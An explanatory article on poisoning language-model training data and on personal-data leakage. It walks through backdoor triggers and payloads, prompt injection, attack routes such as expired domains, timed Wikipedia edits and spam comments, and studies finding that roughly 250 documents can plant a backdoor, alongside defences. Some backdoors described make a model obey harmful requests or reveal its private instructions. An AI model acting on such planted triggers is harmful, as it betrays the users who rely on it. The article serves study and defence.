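# Training-data poisoning and personal data in AI platforms

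## How training data becomes both a way in and a privacy risk

An AI platform is a provider's whole chain of data collection, training, hosting and tools, through which one model serves many customers. Providers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on text that strangers wrote, often about other people. This creates two problems. The first is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The second is privacy, because training data includes personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce it for whoever asks.

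The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2016, users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that updated itself on what people wrote to it, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts both episodes. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and the real cases they list all involve systems that kept learning after release. Large language models give outsiders a different opening, because their developers collect more text than any staff could read.

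### From web page to chatbot

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed on the European market on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Some of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, a program that downloads web pages automatically. OpenAI dates the crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so a page deleted years ago may still be in the collection. OpenAI also used private third-party datasets, conversations from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (unless users opted out), text from its own earlier models, and examples from vendors and experienced professionals.

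It filters the data to reduce personal information but gives no figure for how much remains. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project, which grades these summaries, gave this one a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, close to its marks for Anthropic, Google and Meta. An outsider can learn what kinds of sources were used, but not which individual pages, or which sources were used at each stage of training.

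The training stages are fairly standard. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in text drawn mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, this begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good responses to requests. People then compare alternative answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

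Some developers of coding models now add a stage before post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names four models with a "midtraining" stage that uses hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and material about tool use.

The provider then hosts the finished model and sells access to it. Customers use it as a chatbot or as an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing, editing files or running commands. A planted behaviour can lead the model to write something harmful or, when it is used as an agent, to take harmful actions.

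### Where outsiders can contribute

The public web gives attackers the broadest way into training data, because anyone can publish a page. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before the next developer downloads it. Publishers can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file that the downloader checks, but a hash does not protect against a page that was already malicious when the publisher recorded it.

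*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) sharply distinguishes pretraining, which outsiders can reach through the web, from later stages, where attacks assume access to some part of the developer's pipeline. The distinction is less clear in practice. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or otherwise agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through data platforms, who select preferred answers and test the models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate contractors who supply fine-tuning data. Preference data can also come from upvotes on Reddit.

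Some of these openings give an outsider only limited influence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes generating synthetic training conversations from heavily filtered prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real user queries. A stranger whose queries ended up in WildChat could influence the questions in that training set but could not directly control the answers.

Developers also reuse one another's data and models. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on other groups' open datasets and on examples its makers generated with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other developers start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters that somebody else has released. Whoever prepared the checkpoint could have altered the parameters directly, which the NIST taxonomy classifies separately as model poisoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026),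 in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add the case of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people share online and others merge into their own models.

### Backdoors and prompt injection

Poisoned data can make a model worse at everything, or it can plant a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string, a topic or a situation. The payload is what the model does in response, such as writing a text, calling a tool or running a command. Suppose an attacker publishes many pages in which a made-up product code always comes just before praise for one software firm. If the attack works, an assistant trained on those pages recommends the firm whenever a user mentions the code (the trigger) and gives balanced advice the rest of the time. Li and colleagues prefer to think of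 triggers as conditional patterns rather than single strings, because researchers have built them from long templates, themes and cues that carry over between languages.

Researchers measure the size of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, which is the poisoned share of the training data, or by the absolute number of poisoned documents. The number may be the better guide, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues that the number an attack needs stays almost the same as models and datasets grow. The attack success rate is the share of tests containing the trigger in which the payload appears.

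Prompt injection can do similar harm without touching the training data. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while it is in use, such as a web page that an agent opens or an email that it summarises. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so its direct influence ends once the malicious text has left the model's input, and a customer whose agent never opens the page is unaffected. With poisoning, the page alters the parameters during training, perhaps months before anyone uses the model, and deleting the page afterwards does not reverse the change. An attacker can also combine the two methods by planting a backdoor through training data and later delivering the trigger through a web page that the agent reads.

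Developers test a model before release by scoring its performance on large sets of questions and tasks. Crude poisoning that damages the whole model lowers those scores. A backdoor may not, because the attacker designs it to leave ordinary behaviour intact, and a tester would have to include the trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-token trigger is one of 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences. A million random test prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about a billion such sequences, so the chance of including the trigger is roughly one in a million. A tester would be more likely to include a trigger that consists of an ordinary topic, but would then have to recognise that the odd answer was planted and not just a mistake.

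A backdoor that testing misses reaches every customer, because they all use the same parameters. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the two have identical parameters and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. A backdoor in those parameters would be in all three products, although the safeguards might block some payloads in one and not in another. A backdoor might also pass to a later model trained on the older model's output, if that output carried the pattern. OpenAI, for example, generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

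### How one learning process stores a rule and a phone number

A model picks up a planted rule in the same way as it picks up everything else in pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss:

loss = −log P(text | context)

P(text | context) is the probability the model gave the actual text, given what came before it, and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss rises as the probability falls. Over several tokens the probabilities multiply, so the losses add. After each batch of text, the program changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

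Suppose the training data contains a forum post with the phone number of Maria Keller, an invented person. Before training on the post, the model can only guess the last four digits of her number, with a probability of 0.1 for each. The probability of all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the loss is −log 0.0001 = 9.21. If repeated training on copies of the post raises the probability of each digit to 0.9, the probability of all four becomes 0.66 and the loss falls to 0.42. The attacker's pages with the product code work on the parameters in the same way. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

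| Context | Continuation | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "Paris" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Forum post about Maria Keller | Last four digits of her number | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Question containing the product code | Praise for the firm | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Same question without the code | Praise for the firm | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

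The backdoor is the difference between the last two rows. In the bottom row, the probability of praise stays flat because ordinary pages contain other answers to the ordinary question, so nothing in training raises it.

The formula contains no term for who wrote a text, whether it is true, or whether the person it describes agreed to its use. The training program can reduce the loss on a fact about France, a private phone number or an attacker's rule. These differ in how much the rest of the training data supports them. The model can learn "Paris" from many pages, but no general pattern in language predicts a phone number, so the model can lower its loss on one only by storing it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that some memorisation of this kind is necessary for nearly optimal accuracy, and another that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without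 making assumptions about the attack. If both results carry over to language models, no simple change to the training rule will remove either problem.

Supervised fine-tuning generally uses the same loss as pretraining on a smaller set of examples. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a score. An attacker who supplies preferences can then plant a rule by rating the payload highly whenever the trigger appears.

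### How personal data comes back out

Maria Keller's full name, phone number and email address are direct identifiers because each can point to her without further information. Her postcode, year of birth and work as a vet are indirect identifiers, which point to her only in combination, since she may be the only person who fits all three. A filter can find most phone numbers by their format, but it can't find a sentence about the only vet in a village that way. American sources often call both kinds of identifier personally identifiable information, or PII, while European law has its own test of when a person is identifiable.

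Memorisation means that a model retains specific training content it can reproduce, beyond general patterns. A model that gives Maria Keller's number correctly because it trained on the forum post has memorised it. Extraction means recovering such content by querying the model, as when a stranger types the opening words of the post and receives the rest. According to Vassilev and colleagues, extraction tends to work better the more the attacker already knows. They also warn that a model may attach a real email address to the wrong owner.

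Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, proving that Maria Keller's record was in the training data reveals her diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record. A common method is to compute the model's loss on the record and infer membership if the loss falls below a threshold. A loss of 0.42 on the real digits in her record, compared with about 9.21 on random digits, would be strong evidence of membership. A low loss on "Paris" wouldn't be evidence, because the model would predict that word well whether or not it had trained on the particular page. The attacker needs the model's probabilities to calculate the loss, and not every service returns them.

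Reconstruction means recovering missing personal details about a particular person or record. For example, someone who has a medical note with Maria Keller's name blacked out might use a model trained on the original note to recover the name. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes data reconstruction, which recovers the contents of training records, from attribute inference, which recovers one sensitive detail about a person from others the attacker already has.

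Re-identification, or deanonymisation, means linking text or data without a name to a real person, such as matching an anonymous post about life in a village practice to Maria Keller's professional profile. An investigator can use a model to do this even if the model was not trained on anything about her, which may be why the NIST index of attacks has no entry for re-identification.

Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a number that the developer chooses. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1. Small values reduce accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. The guarantee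 limits both membership inference and reconstruction from the model, but it cannot prevent re-identification from text that an investigator gives the model when using it. It is also weaker when the same information appears in many records. If Maria Keller's number appears on fifty pages, a limit on the influence of one page protects her much less. Such a limit also does less to constrain an attacker who plants fifty poisoned pages.

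## Getting poisoned text into a web crawl through public comments

An attacker who publishes poisoned pages still has to get them into somebody's training data. Most research on poisoning skips this step and assumes the attacker already controls part of the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into real datasets.

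### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

An attacker can poison a dataset by buying domains on its list of web addresses after their owners let them lapse. Carlini and colleagues priced the lapsed domains in ten image datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. They then bought six domains from each dataset, set them to return only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

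To test whether such a small share would matter, the researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots in 2022, the software copied articles in the same order and at nearly the same pace each time, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before the software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

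"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" uses 18 months of edit history to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them just before they were copied into a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to stop anyone from reaching those shares.

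Both weaknesses have remedies. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, but checking them also discards many good images. Five years after one dataset was first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million of its images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing an image is enough to break the match. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections. Neither idea helps with Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted original of the whole web to compare it with.

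### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, while Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067%. They consider an attacker who owns no websites and has no access to the developer's data, code or model. The attacker uses a program to post comments under other people's articles, then waits for a crawler to collect them.

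Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempt on a given page ends with poison in the finished dataset:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that the page lets outsiders add text. The second is the chance that the added text remains after software converts the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page passes the developer's filters. Each later factor applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

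Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they took saved copies of such pages and replaced the real comments with invented questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to discard menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

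The third factor covers curation, the filtering that developers do before training. Rules on things like length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those as English, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what remained. Multiplied together:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055, or about 5.5%

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

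An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the dataset must therefore try n/0.0013 pages. In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and getting that many into the dataset would require trying roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the program would skip them and post only about 6,300 comments, which an ordinary spammer could easily do.

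An attacker would probably have to try more pages than estimated. The 3.4% figure includes all pages with comments, but many of them require an account to post. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) had forms open to anyone. If the same share held in the main sample, an attacker without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment goes up.

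Graf and colleagues simulated all of this rather than post on live websites, which could have harmed the sites and their users. They also set up private copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, and confirmed that an automated program could post there without an account and that the text remained after extraction.

The filters did little to single out poisoned pages. Pages with their original comments survived curation 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment under a long article barely changes the score.

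Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to do this, so the number of comments needed to poison 250 documents is a better measure of the danger.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work for getting text into the crawl, though they look like an even easier route because anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, while an automated advertisement arrives later, when the reader's browser runs a script. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

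Some crawlers run the scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. About three quarters of the slots then held a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either Google's topic suggestions or stray code.

Comments face one more obstacle at some developers, who have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which paraphrased poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of poison on roughly 250 to 310 pages each:

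| Poison | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger string | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes crude poison because a paraphrase tends to drop meaningless strings. In the third row, the harmful content survived on 70% of pages, but without the trigger it can't form the intended backdoor. A good paraphrase does preserve the meaning of an ordinary claim, such as that one carmaker is better than another. An attacker who uses a topic as the trigger therefore loses only about a third of the poison at this stage.

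### What the poison did to trained models

Graf and colleagues then trained models on this last kind of poison, adding controlled amounts directly to the training data. They chose three pairs of real companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short exchanges for each pair that favoured the first company on grounds such as safety or cost. They put 40 of each set into the training data and kept 20 for testing.

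They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens were poisoned. They also trained a clean model of each size for comparison. All the models then had supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

The test compared the probabilities that a model gave to two versions of the same answer, identical except that the company names were swapped. The score is how often the model preferred the version that favoured the attacker's company. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% of a model with no preference. The table gives the rise over the clean model in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning:

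| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Share of effect left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

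Before fine-tuning, even the lowest poison rate moved the two largest models by about 11 points. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The remaining effect in the two largest is so small and irregular that it may be partly noise. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, the highest poison rate left a smaller effect than the middle one.

These figures come from poison written as a chat transcript with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison without labels, which would be the hardest to spot, did almost as well before fine-tuning, raising the largest model's score by 18.2 points. After fine-tuning, that model showed no measurable preference, scoring 0.3 points below the clean one.

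The amounts of poison were also much larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poisoning rate came to about 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is around 10,000 comments in the dataset, and by the HALFLIFE figures an attacker would have to post about 260,000 for that many to be included. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same rate would require posting about 50 million. An attacker would need far fewer if a fixed number of documents is enough at any scale, but Graf and colleagues did not test a fixed number. Their results make it plausible that comments could reach a training set, but it is much less certain that those comments would change what a commercial assistant tells its users.

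### Curation as a defence

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers' extraction programs either drop comments or filter them more strictly than the article. Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag text that visitors added in between. Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts and remove repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there would close many of them to automated posting at once.

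Dropping all comments would also discard much of the natural conversation that developers want. In AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, says he thinks developers will accept some poisoned text from Reddit to get the vocabulary and jargon of real people.

Ordinary quality filters don't keep out propaganda, because much of it is competently written. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open pretraining datasets whose developers had already filtered them for quality. Most state media publish for human readers, so these articles are not a poisoning attack, but an attacker who writes equally well could expect to get text through the same filters.

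Blocking particular sources is more effective against a known campaign. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed every domain under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, so the network's main aim was apparently to flood training data. Blocking domains works here because the network publishes on its own sites, but it would not remove the same claims from comments on a local newspaper's website.

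### Attempts outside the laboratory

The Pravda network is the largest documented attempt to poison training data, but its effect on trained models is unclear. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses. But many chatbots search the web before answering, so that figure alone can't show whether the models learned the claims in training or retrieved them from the web.

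Most reports of successful poisoning have the same problem. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search. A day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a model on it and release the result.

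In January 2026, activists started Poison Fountain, a project that tries to damage AI models. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a supply of computer code full of errors. Futurism, citing The Register, reported that the project's members work for major American AI companies and hope to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Poison Fountain doesn't need open comment forms because the site owners cooperate, but its code still has to get past each AI developer's filters.

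The Reddit group r/poisonai, which also dates from January, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd false news for AI systems to pick up, including a story that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President Vance bit him. Dellinger (2026) reported on 25 June, in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, that the search engine DuckDuckGo had repeated the death as fact in its AI-generated answers. DuckDuckGo builds these answers with models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing again suggests that a model drew on the posts in search results. The false answer later disappeared. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

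TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement's larger goal is to make future models less reliable, but none of these accounts reports a measured effect on a trained model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-domain attack in two image datasets and found none. Outsiders would have difficulty measuring an effect even if it existed. Graf and colleagues could compare each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can train a clean copy of ChatGPT or Gemini.

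## The 250-document experiment

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a paper published in October 2025 by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch on public text mixed with poison they had generated themselves, none of which concerned real people. They assumed an attacker who can add documents to the training data but has no access to the model.

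### From percentages to documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining measured the attacker's power as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They planted three backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons of products and facts. After post-training, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor also survived when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the tokens, or 1 million.

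If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are better protected than small ones because they train on more data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. But Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poisoned data mattered, because all their models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A poison rate of 0.001% was therefore always 1 million tokens.

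### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish backdoor but increased the amount of clean data along with the size of the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset.

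The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. They trained every version three times with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of a training run, for a total of 72 models (8 datasets × 3 poison counts × 3 seeds).

To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

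perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Before training on the forum post, the model's loss on the last four digits of Maria Keller's number was 9.21, or 2.30 per token. That is a perplexity of exp(2.30) = 10, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After training, the perplexity would be 1.1.

The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was visibly degraded at that level.

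No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, the attack worked at every size, and the average rise was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The last two columns of this table are approximate readings from charts that Anthropic published with the study:

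| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity began to rise | Rise in perplexity near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

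The smallest model had about 22 times the poison rate of the largest but had the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents, backdoor strength was similar across the four model sizes.

Model size and dataset size grow together in this table, so one might mask the effect of the other. The extra runs keep model size fixed and use half or double the data. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

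The results are also closer to those of Zhang and colleagues than the two papers' headline findings suggest. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect at 1 million tokens but not at 100,000. The documents and success measures differed, so the comparison is rough, but the threshold in both experiments was a few hundred thousand tokens.

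### Why the count could matter more than the share

Clean text almost never contains a made-up trigger, so adding more of it does not directly train the model to change what it predicts after that trigger. If the poison instead teaches a bias about a well-known company, ordinary pages about the company train the model away from that bias. The poison rate may therefore matter more when the trigger is a common topic, a case Souly and colleagues did not test.

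Clean text could still erode a backdoor indirectly, since every batch changes the same parameters. In the largest model's training data, an average of about a billion clean tokens separated one poisoned document from the next, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's. The backdoor formed anyway, so the clean text must have undone little of what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater dilution.

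The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. A gradient step is the change that the training program makes to the model's parameters after each batch. Ten poisoned documents in ten different batches produce ten steps towards the backdoor, each building on the last, while ten in the same batch produce only one. Consistent with this, the model needed more poisoned documents to reach the same success rate when the researchers put more of them in each batch. In a realistic attack, a few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens would rarely share a batch, so the number of documents and the number of steps would be nearly the same.

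Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial mathematical explanation. They analyse a very simple classifier and ask how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an input away from ordinary data. For a poison rate π, the required strength is proportional to:

π<sup>−1/2</sup> if the classifier can only reweight fixed features

π<sup>−1/4</sup> if it can also learn a new feature

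Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and only 3.2 times as strong in the second. Neural networks learn features, which helps explain why tiny poison rates are enough. But the theory predicts that the trigger must get somewhat stronger as the rate falls, whereas the trigger stayed the same in the 72 models. Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on synthetic data and small images, not on language models.

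The poison rate does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with various shares of random poison and measured how much their perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε<sup>a</sup>

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A project like Poison Fountain would therefore have to produce more poison as datasets grow, though someone planting a backdoor might not have to.

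### Language switching and fine-tuning

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They made each poisoned example by inserting a trigger into an ordinary text and machine-translating the next 300 tokens into German.

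The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and measured attack success as the share of triggered generations that switched to German. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates. In another test, they started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and each time the attack reached a high success rate after four fully poisoned batches. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made little difference. Those four batches contained about 4,100 examples, though, so the number needed is constant only when the poison is spread out in a similar way.

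The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, and it still answered in English when the trigger was absent.

In fine-tuning, the attacker has to get examples into a smaller and usually more closely checked dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They used mostly model-generated questions and answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results in a formula for the success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

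success rate = 0.86 × n<sup>−(0.86<sup>β</sup>)</sup>

For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. This small increase is why the paper's title has "near-constant" instead of "constant". The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

The researchers repeated the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, so an attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't know in advance exactly how many to use.

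### How further training weakens a backdoor

Most developers train a model further after it has seen the last poisoned document. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had arranged the poisoned documents, but they tried only three arrangements and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. Fine-tuning was more effective at removing the backdoor. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

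They also imitated safety training by giving the German-switching models German questions with English answers. A hundred examples reduced the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero on Pythia. This test favours the defender because the new examples contradict the payload. A developer who did not know the payload was German text would have no reason to write them.

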